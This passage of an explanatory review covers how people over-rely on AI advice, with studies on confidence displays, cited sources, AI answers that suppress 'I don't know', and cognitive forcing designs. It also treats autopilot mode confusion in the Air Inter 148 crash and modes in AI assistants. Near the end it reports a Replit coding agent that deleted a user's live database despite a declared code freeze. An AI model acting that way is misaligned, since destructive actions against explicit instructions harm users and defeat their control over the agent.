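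If the figures for the logic questions are accurate, highlighting leads to better decisions only when the AI's advice is wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements. A good model would often fall below that, and its users would then lose more by rejecting correct text than they gained by catching mistakes.

On the logic questions, a fixed reminder to verify the advice was the only one of three designs that significantly improved people's overall ability to tell when to follow the AI. It did not do so for the jars. The logic result suggests that a notice under every reply can help. Such a notice can't show which answer is wrong, but it may make people more careful for a while. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it, and each of their participants saw only four pieces of advice.

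More detailed confidence information does not necessarily make people more cautious either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw either a single score for the answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word.

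People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores (73% against 67%), both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw scores for each step clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would help if the scores were good, but the researchers note that models often remain overconfident when wrong. The shading may have backfired because so much of a wrong answer looked safe, though the experiment didn't test this. The three displays also used different methods to estimate confidence, so the effect of detail is hard to separate from that of the method.

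Word-level shading also shares a weakness with token probabilities in free text. A word can have a low probability only because the model could have worded the fact differently, and readers can't tell from the shading whether the uncertainty is about the wording or the fact.

Interfaces can also highlight the support for an answer instead of doubts about it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the facts in an answer that came from the user's question. These highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to convince people that wrong answers were correct. An answer can repeat facts from the question accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

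### Helping users choose what to check

A list of doubtful passages leaves the user to work out what might be wrong with each one. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that highlights possible problems in a long answer, from single words to contradictions between sentences, and ranks them in a side panel. Clicking on a problem opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

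For individual claims, the ranking uses the estimated chance that the claim is unsupported, the (1 − p) in the checking rule. It doesn't account for how serious an error would be, so a doubtful birthplace can rank above a slightly less doubtful dose, even though the dose matters far more.

Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each imagined preparing background material for a teammate and had five chances to check claims in a long answer. They did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same method to estimate confidence in individual claims.

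| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Average time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Right verdicts on the claims checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and time were statistically significant, but the difference in correct verdicts was not. U-Lens helped people find claims worth checking but did not clearly make them better at judging those claims. Participants also reported less mental effort when using it.

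The figures also give a rough idea of how often a check succeeds. Nearly all the claims people checked with U-Lens contained an error, but people judged the claims correctly less than three-quarters of the time. If the checking rule used that success rate, the break-even point in the first example would be about 93% instead of 95%. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen answers with a moderate number of errors, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

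Participants worried most about unmarked text. One said of a mistake in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", while others did extra work to find what the system had missed. Six participants said that going from target to target could break up their reading or weaken their grasp of the whole answer.

*SpanUQ* warns that readers may take the absence of a highlight to mean that somebody has checked the text. Its method makes this worse by giving the lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that the model repeats every time, so the worst errors can look the safest.

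One response is to colour every phrase according to how likely it is to be true. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), users preferred this design, and people who had thought an error-filled answer was accurate trusted it less after seeing the colours. But the researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so they controlled how accurate the colours were. If a real model gave a false phrase a high score, the interface would colour it as true, which could be worse than showing no colours.

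### Sources that nobody opens

A source can help users catch an error that every confidence estimate misses, because it lets them compare the answer with something outside the model. Warren and colleagues' interviewees valued sources as proof they could inspect, and often wanted them alongside a confidence score. To catch such an error, users have to open the source and check that it exists, supports the claim and is reliable.

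Yet a link can increase trust by being there. One interviewee said it made it seem that the system "actually went in and did research". In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants could not open the source icons, because they were part of a screenshot, but the icons still earned slightly more trust than percentages. (Some of the people in the percentage group had seen 30%, so this was not an even contest.)

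*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined which features of an answer people use to judge it. In its first study, participants thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT, and said that explanations, inconsistencies and sources influenced them. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, their final answer agreed with it in nine cases and disagreed in four. The study was too small to show reliably how common such mistakes are.

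According to Warren and colleagues, the same research found that sources made people more confident in their own answers. People who verified the sources also got better at telling when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. People who didn't open the sources therefore mainly gained confidence.

Opening a source can quickly expose a bad answer. Some links in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment were broken or irrelevant, and a few participants took this as a sign that the AI had made a mistake. Interviewees had also come across links to pages that did not exist, but they admitted that they might not open sources when in a hurry. This fits the low rate of clicks in Kim and colleagues' study of doubt expressed in words.

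The checking rule implies that interfaces should make answers easier to check. If a short excerpt from the source cuts the effort of checking from 5 to 1, the break-even point in the first example rises from 95% to 99%, and many more answers become worth checking. Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for excerpts tied to particular claims, and preferred a list that opened within the conversation over a pop-up window. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people pay more attention to evidence behind a dropdown button than to a link to another site.

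An excerpt makes it easier to see whether the source supports the claim, but the chatbot chooses which lines to show. For the man with the headache, it could accurately quote a medicines agency on how much ibuprofen an adult can take, but leave out the next paragraph, which warns people on his tablets not to take ibuprofen.

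## AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer can leave the question open even if they have no better answer, and this is often sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. The paper is a July 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, according to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which includes an interview with Capraro.

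In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could decline any question. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the question about Monica's car but often got the others right.

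### How often people declined to answer

Participants in the AI groups of Studies 1a to 3 could click to get the model's answer to each question. In Study 1a, the model replied live but failed on about 10% of requests, so the later studies used replies saved from that experiment. In Study 4, a saved reply appeared automatically beside every question. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, but counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. They reported accuracy only for Studies 2 to 4.

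| Study | People | AI advice | Paid for accuracy | Declined: no AI / AI | Right: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | | On request | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | 843 | On request | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | | On request | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
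| 4 | 853 | Unasked | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 | | Unasked | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

People with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", and most of the extra answers they gave were wrong. In the unpaid half of Study 4, people without AI advice answered 38% of the questions wrong, compared with 92% for people with it. Accuracy fell by more than half in every unpaid comparison, so AI advice also replaced some answers that people would have got right.

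Many participants seem to have copied the AI's answers. Of the 18 saved replies, one (that the turtle in *Momo* is green) was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another was partly right. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6% to 11%, close to what the unpaid AI groups scored.

Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. With AI, they averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. People without AI declined to answer less often in this study than in the others, possibly because asking about confidence encouraged guessing.

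Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In Study 3, unpaid participants requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so they saw nearly all of it. An interface that puts an "Ask AI" button beside every question may therefore have much the same effect as one that displays the answer automatically.

### What payment changed

In half of the conditions in Studies 2 to 4, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong.

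In Study 2, which stated the rule only at the start, payment did not significantly change how often people declined. Studies 3 and 4 repeated the rule with every question, and people with AI then declined 7% or 8% of the time instead of 1% or 2%. Payment also made people request advice less often, from 5.4 to 4.9 questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Their accuracy rose but stayed well below that of people without AI.

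Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined to answer. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. Even so, under the payment rule, the average person with AI in Study 4 would have lost about 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for someone without it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

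### Why the wrong advice matters

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people said "I don't know" less often because a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which they decide they know enough to respond. The advice was nearly always wrong, so the fall can't be explained by people having learned something from it.

Someone who feels 76% sure will answer under any ordinary threshold, so the confidence figures may also mean that people kept the same threshold and wrongly believed they had reached it. The experiments can't show whether this happened or people lowered their threshold. The difference matters for design because accurate confidence information could correct false certainty, but it might do less for people who have become too willing to answer while still in doubt. They might need an easy way to leave the question open, such as a "still not sure" button.

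The experiments also can't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. Participants didn't know the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and it is reasonable to trust a tool that has usually been right. They may also have assumed a tool supplied by researchers was there to help. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. If it did, much of the reduction would be a gain, because people would be giving correct answers instead.

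Capraro told IBM that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". Earlier research cited in the paper found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), an announcement from the same month, reports research in which people made too little use of good advice. Few people have a firm view about a turtle's colour, which may explain some of the difference but not all of it, because some participants gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

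### Cognitive surrender

Unlike film trivia, puzzles have answers that people can check by reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

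Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* describes a study in which participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Over half chose to use it. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Some who followed a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, because the test is designed to produce mistakes.

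Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call these two System 1 and System 2, and Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, reports their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two. Puzzle experiments can't establish that, but they do show that people accept wrong answers they could have checked with simple arithmetic.

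As Marcoccia and colleagues summarise the results, people who consulted a faulty chatbot became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer. But their experiments included correct advice, so the high rate of acceptance is not limited to tools that are nearly always wrong.

### Four ways to make people judge answers better

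Welsch (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, tested four additions to an AI assistant against the assistant alone. The experiment had 917 participants and used 12 planning and organising problems. The additions came from a larger collection, partly drawn from 30 suggestions by 11 experts:

- A reliability card for each task, giving the user a cue about how far to rely on the help.
- Contrasting replies, which gave the user differing responses to compare.
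- Pause points, which interrupted the work so that the user could take stock.
- Reflection after each problem, when the user looked back on it.

Reliability cards and contrasting replies made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate and reduced overconfidence. They also made people's confidence a better indicator of which answers were right across all the problems taken together, but the experiment did not establish an average improvement when right and wrong answers to the same problem were compared. Nor did it establish that any of the additions improved performance.

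Suppose, for example, that 100 people attempt an easy problem, which 80 get right, and a hard one, which 40 get right. Without a reliability card, everyone is 75% confident in both answers. They are overconfident by 15 points on average, and their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Now they see a card with a warning about the hard problem, and everyone reports 80% confidence on the easy one and 40% on the hard one. The overconfidence disappears, and discrimination across the two problems rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, because people now know which problem is hard. But nobody has changed an answer, and within each problem, the people who were wrong are still as confident as those who were right.

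Contrasting replies could work the same way, since disagreement between them suggests that a problem is difficult. To perform better, people also need a way to find the right answer, which the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked when the AI told them it was unsure. People who can ask for help or decline to answer still benefit from judging their own work more accurately.

AI can also improve people's performance without improving their self-assessment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 and 452 people logic problems like those in the US law-school admission test. In the first, AI raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. The paper argues that AI weakens the usual link between the quality of people's work and their ability. A novice who uses AI to produce an expert-looking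 answer can easily mistake the system's skill for their own.

Feedback about how people use AI may not fix this. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some participants saw a screen titled "Your AI use on Problem n" after some of the problems. It described what they had asked the assistant for and which parts they had worked through themselves, and a bar showed how the work was divided, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback led people to hand less work to the assistant but did not significantly improve their predictions of their own scores, which makes sense because knowing who did the work doesn't tell people whether the answer is right.

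### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An older approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes three such designs. One shows the AI's answer only on request, one asks people to make their own decision first, and one makes them wait 30 seconds.

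Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, the designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. A company could therefore add such a design for everyone and mainly help those who were already inclined to think.

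User ratings are a poor guide to what works. In a survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people rated vague warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred specific prompts such as "double-check for accuracy". The specific wording may well be better, but the survey measured what people liked rather than whether they caught more mistakes.

Showing an answer only when people pressed a button had little effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, because people pressed it for most questions. The button makes people pause only if they have something to think about first. People making a decision with the facts in front of them can form a view before pressing it, but they can't work out the colour of the turtle in *Momo* if they have never seen it.

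The kind of thinking an exercise prompts also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared two such exercises in AI-assisted writing. The "Assumptions" group overlooked errors in the AI's output significantly less often than the "WhatIf" group. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no exercise, so an extra step can take users' time without clearly helping them catch errors.

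Asking participants to answer first may also affect experiments that aren't meant to test this. Bo and colleagues point out that their participants answered the logic and jar questions before seeing any advice, which was in effect a forcing exercise. In ordinary use, many people would go straight to the AI, so highlights and reminders might work differently outside the laboratory.

A gentler version lets people choose whether to answer first. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solved two puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, with prepared ChatGPT prompts. One group got ChatGPT's reply immediately. The other could first choose an answer unaided or skip that step, because the researchers wanted a nudge that people could easily avoid. This lets people who need help now get it, though the people most inclined to defer to the AI may also be the most likely to skip the step.

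### When an interface should hold back an answer

When an AI withholds its answers, the number of right answers people lose depends on how often the AI is right and how well they do alone. Suppose someone gets 60% of a set of questions right alone, and follows right and wrong advice at the rates in Shaw and Nave's experiment. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she gets at least 83% right with its help (0.90 × 92.7%). She gets up to 85% if she also finds the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one. Without the AI's answers, she would therefore get at least 23 fewer questions right in every hundred.

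If the AI is right only half the time, its advice lowers the user's score to between 46% and 56%. To break even, the AI must be right between 55% and 65% of the time, depending on how well she does when she rejects wrong advice. These figures are illustrative, because people might follow an AI less once they notice its mistakes. But a designer who knows that a model is usually wrong about obscure film details has good reason to make it say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

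Asking for the user's answer first is a smaller intervention, because the AI still gives its answer. It makes most sense when the user knows something useful and has time to think. A doctor reading a scan may notice something the system missed, and comparing two independent opinions can reveal a mistake. Answering first also gives people practice, which they will need if they have to take over from the system, as Bainbridge warned. Asking first is much less suitable for someone who needs a foreign road sign translated, and could be dangerous for someone asking what to do about an overdose.

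The man with the headache would gain little from having to guess whether ibuprofen is safe with his tablets. He asked because he didn't know, and he might remember a wrong guess. The chatbot could help him more by waiting to answer until he says which tablets he takes.

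## Air Inter 148 and confusion about autopilot modes

A person can understand a machine's output and still be wrong about its mode, the setting that determines what an input or display means. A typist who doesn't realize caps lock is on soon sees the capital letters, but a pilot who is wrong about an autopilot's mode may not find out in time to correct the mistake.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The leading explanation is that the crew entered a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the evidence for this explanation and the alternatives that the investigators could not rule out.

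### The last minutes of the flight

The captain had planned to approach the runway from the north-east and then circle to land from the other end. The controller expected a direct approach from the south-west. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts established by the investigation* (1993), neither side knew their plans differed until the aircraft was almost at the airport. The captain's plan would now have meant a delay, so he switched to the south-western approach, and the controller guided the aircraft back by radar to begin it.

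The captain gave the descent angle as 3.3 degrees in his briefing for the new approach. The final turn was too tight and left the aircraft to one side of the approach track. Both pilots concentrated on correcting this. They began the descent from about 5,000 feet, at the right distance from the airport, 58 seconds before the crash.

The captain noticed the aircraft speeding up and extended the airbrakes, but did not question why it was accelerating. Sixteen seconds before impact he said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend". The co-pilot was reporting their position relative to the approach track at that moment, and neither pilot acted on the remark. An automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet one second before the aircraft struck the trees.

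The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which warns crews that they are about to fly into terrain. France did not require one, and Air Inter had rejected early versions because they gave too many nuisance alerts. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an online account of the accident, adds that the airline had started buying improved equipment for its A320s but had not begun installing it. The investigators concluded that such a system would most likely have prevented the crash.

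### How 3.3 could become 3,300

An aircraft's rate of descent is its speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at 145 knots a 3.3-degree descent is

145 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

The autopilot descended at almost four times that rate. The aircraft was actually moving at about 170 knots over the ground, so descending at 3,300 feet per minute put it on a path of about 11 degrees. On a 3.3-degree path, it would have passed the crash site at about 4,000 feet, well above the 2,710-foot summit.

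The pilots set the descent on a panel below the windscreen. A button in the middle of the panel switched between flight path angle mode and vertical speed mode. A single knob, some distance to the right, set the value in both modes, and a single window displayed it:

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degrees | 100 feet per minute |
| 33 clicks from zero | 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet per minute |
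| Window in 1992 | -3.3 | -33 |
| Window after the redesign | -3.3 | -3300 |
| Descent rate at 145 knots | About 850 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

One full turn of the knob was 32 clicks, so either setting took the same hand movement, slightly more than one turn. The window also showed which mode was active, but in letters a third the size of the digits. A button identical to the mode button sat right beside the knob and switched an altitude display to metres.

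### How certain the explanation is

The flight recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators worked it out by simulating the descent. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also eases the nose up before it reaches the chosen rate. In the simulation, it did this at 1,965 feet per minute in flight path angle mode and at 2,250 in vertical speed mode, and the recording matched the second figure. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode.

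They were much less sure why. They kept three explanations and called the first two "quite probable" and the third "not very probable":

- The captain believed he was in flight path angle mode, because he forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button.
- He knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 from memory, because 3.3 was the number in his briefing.
- The equipment failed, either because the mode button did not work or because the panel passed the wrong value to the autopilot.

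Reported incidents offer some support for that ranking. They suggested that A320 crews chose the wrong vertical mode, and took some time to notice, about once in 100,000 flying hours, and that a panel passed on a corrupted value about once in a million hours. Both figures are rough because, as the commission warned, reporting systems always miss cases.

The FAA describes the mode mistake as "highly probable", which is firmer than the official report's wording. The commission said it could not show that the layout of the controls alone had caused the error, but concluded that the design made such errors more likely, particularly for a crew new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61.

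### What mode confusion is

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots' trouble with modes in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). They define "mode awareness" as a person's ability to follow and anticipate what an automated system does. Pilots who lose it ask what the system is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next.

Strictly, only the first explanation of the Strasbourg crash is mode confusion. If the captain instead dialled 33 from memory, he knew the mode but entered the wrong number. Either way, he was wrong about what the aircraft was doing and apparently felt no need to ask. A confused user may therefore feel and seem confident.

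Three design faults make this more likely. One is a mode change that the user did not command. In vertical speed mode, the A320's autopilot would switch to another mode by itself if the aircraft flew too fast for its flap setting. This protects the aircraft but can surprise the crew. Pilots can also change modes by accident. On a Boeing 767, a hand holding the speed brake lever can touch the switch for go-around mode, which is meant for abandoning a landing. The Flight Safety Foundation explains this in an article on the 2019 crash of Atlas Air flight 3591, which killed all three people on board. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), the official US report, lists accidental activation of that mode and the crew's performance among the safety issues.

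Inconsistent behaviour also causes mistakes, because people learn a rule in one mode and apply it in another. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, according to Boeing research quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

The A320 had the third fault, weak feedback. Its main flight display showed the heading, altitude and speed that the pilots had selected, but not the selected rate or angle of descent. The needle for actual vertical speed only went up to 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, pilots had to read a two-digit number, which turned amber during a steep descent near the ground. The commission thought this crew might never have seen the amber warning, even in training.

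### The standard remedies and what each can catch

The first remedy is a fixed place that always shows the active mode. Regulators had certified the A320 on condition that it had such a display, and a button's position did not count as one. A strip on each pilot's main display showed the modes and drew a box around any new one for ten seconds. But a pilot had to look within about two degrees of the text to read it. The box also couldn't help a pilot who had pressed the wrong button. The mode hadn't changed, so he would have had to notice that no box had appeared.

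Airlines therefore also require pilots to call out mode changes. Reading the new mode aloud makes one pilot look at the strip and tells the other what has changed. Air Inter's procedures required these calls, but the crew left out many of them. Before a cargo plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013, the captain switched to vertical speed mode without telling the first officer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US investigators cited this among the crew's failures but also found that fatigue had played a major role.

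The last remedy is cross-checking, in which the pilots check each other's work and compare the aircraft's position with the plan. At nine nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon, Air Inter 148 was about 550 feet below the minimum height for that distance, and neither pilot called out the height.

These remedies catch different mistakes. Applied to the explanations for Strasbourg, they compare as follows:

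| Could it have revealed the error? | Wrong mode | Right mode, wrong number | Wrong value passed to autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits in the window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calling out the mode | Yes | No | No |
| Autopilot's target on the main display | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it shows the value received |
| Checking height against distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commission asked for the first and third of these in its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993). Airbus changed the window to show vertical speed in full, although regulators never ordered airlines to make the change. The A320's main display now also shows the selected rate or angle.

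Air Inter also stopped pairing two pilots new to the A320. The commission's *Steps taken and additional recommendations* (1993) gives the usual threshold as 300 hours on the aircraft. In 2006, the United States changed its autopilot rule to require designs that minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing. A working group that reported to the FAA in 2013 was still concerned that crews sometimes had trouble with the systems that manage an aircraft's path, according to AIN's *Flight Deck Automation Group Publishes Recommendations* (2013).

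### Modes in AI assistants

AI assistants also have modes, though the user types into much the same box in all of them. One setting determines which model answers, and others determine whether it can search the web, use stored memories, or take actions such as deleting files.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, an automatic switch in ChatGPT sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned for longer. The switch broke for part of a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users had judged GPT-5 partly on replies from a model the switch should not have chosen. They had not asked for the change of model, and the name on the screen did not show it.

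Confusion about whether an AI agent may act can do more damage. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code freeze" and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and no setting in the product enforced it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes.

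A label for such a mode would have helped Lemkin only if the software also blocked the agent from making changes. The label should also show the setting's effect, as "-3300" does. A new user would learn very little from "Agent mode" but could see the risk in "Can delete records in your live database."

The man with the headache could make a mistake that is harder to notice. He might ask about "my tablets" because he believes the chatbot remembers them from last month, when he has opened a chat that doesn't use memory. The answer would be about blood-pressure tablets in general. If the note "This chat can't see your saved medicines" appeared beside the answer, he would notice his mistake before he acted.

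Assistants could also announce changes, as pilots do. In September 2025, after OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model partway through, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the chatbot would name the active model if asked. An announcement would be better, because users who don't suspect a change have no reason to ask.

### What European guidance and pilots ask of AI in the cockpit

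The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person in a team (Level 2). Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the system carries out set tasks under a person's direction, and collaboration, in which the person and the system adapt to each other as they work towards a shared goal.

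According to the paper, designers should give users clear, timely explanations and indicate how reliable the output is. If procedures require a person to validate a decision, the system should request that validation. A system that collaborates with a person should also help maintain a shared picture of the situation between them. These requirements address Sarter and Woods' three questions, but they are guidance for companies seeking approval, not binding law.

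In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. It accepted comments until 10 February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, offered a more detailed checklist in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). Its 165 requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready to use the system. Kirwan applied them to two prototypes, one for the cockpit and one for air traffic control. This tested whether designers can use the list, which is easier to establish than whether it prevents accidents.

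Pilots' associations are most concerned that airlines will use automation to justify removing a pilot. The European Cockpit Association and the international federation IFALPA oppose plans to leave one pilot alone at the controls, even if only during cruise. They have an obvious interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but an EASA-commissioned study published in 2025 also found insufficient evidence that such flights would be as safe as current ones, and listed reduced cross-checking as a hazard.

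The Strasbourg flight partly supports the associations' case. The co-pilot corrected a wrong altimeter setting and warned the captain that the final turn was too tight. He did not notice the descent because he, like the captain, was watching the approach track.

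## How people and language models establish what they mean

The captain of Air Inter 148 and the Strasbourg controller planned for different approaches without realising it. A conversation with a chatbot can go wrong in much the same way when the system works on something other than what the user wants, but each reply sounds sensible enough for the conversation to continue.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how people usually make sure they understand each other, a process they call "grounding" because it adds to the speakers' common ground. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had checked those last words. They call saying something the "presentation phase"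 and what follows the "acceptance phase", which lasts until both people have evidence that the listener understood.

The most basic evidence of understanding is continued attention. Listeners also nod, say "uh huh", or give replies that fit, as Barbara's "no" fits a question about a car. People give more evidence when exact words matter. In another of the recordings, one speaker reads out a book's number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. How much evidence people want depends on what they are doing, because they aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes".

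People in conversation try to keep their joint effort low. Clark and Brennan take this idea from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, since working out a perfect one alone could take longer. People also prefer to correct their own mistakes, which usually takes fewer turns than having someone else point them out.

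### One request with five assumptions

Suppose a woman types "Book me something near the office on Friday" to an assistant that can search the web and make bookings. Her words leave at least five things open:

| Her words | Possible assumption | Clarifying question | Confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" | It may pay a deposit | "Can I pay a deposit?" | "with a £20 deposit" | "Cancel it and get the £20 back" |
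| "me" | One person | "How many people?" | "for one" | "There are four of us" |
| "something" | A restaurant table | "A meal or a meeting room?" | "a table for lunch" | "I meant a meeting room" |
| "near the office" | The office in her profile | "Which office?" | "by the King Street office" | "I'm at the other site this week" |
| "on Friday" | This Friday at 12:30 | "This Friday or next?" | "this Friday at 12:30" | "No, next Friday" |

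A colleague could settle most of these without asking, because he knows where she works and what she usually does on Fridays. The assistant has to ask or guess. If it replies, "Done, your table is at 12:30," she can see how it interpreted her request, which is the kind of evidence Clark and Brennan describe, but by then it has paid the deposit. In ordinary conversation, a misunderstanding that comes out in the next reply has usually wasted only a few words, but when that reply reports an action, the misunderstanding may already have done harm.

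A rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose each of the five assumptions has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9^5, or 59%. If a wrong booking causes her 20 units of trouble, acting at once causes an expected 0.41 × 20 = 8.2 units. Asking five questions at one unit each causes 5. One message that states all five assumptions might take 1 unit to read and 2 more to correct if any are wrong, for an expected total of 1 + 0.41 × 2 = 1.8 units.

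Asking her to confirm causes the least trouble here, provided she reads the confirmation before pressing "OK". But if undoing a wrong booking took 3 units of trouble, acting at once would cause only 1.2 units on average, and the assistant should book the table without asking.

### How often chatbots check what people mean

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared what people and a language model said at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message.

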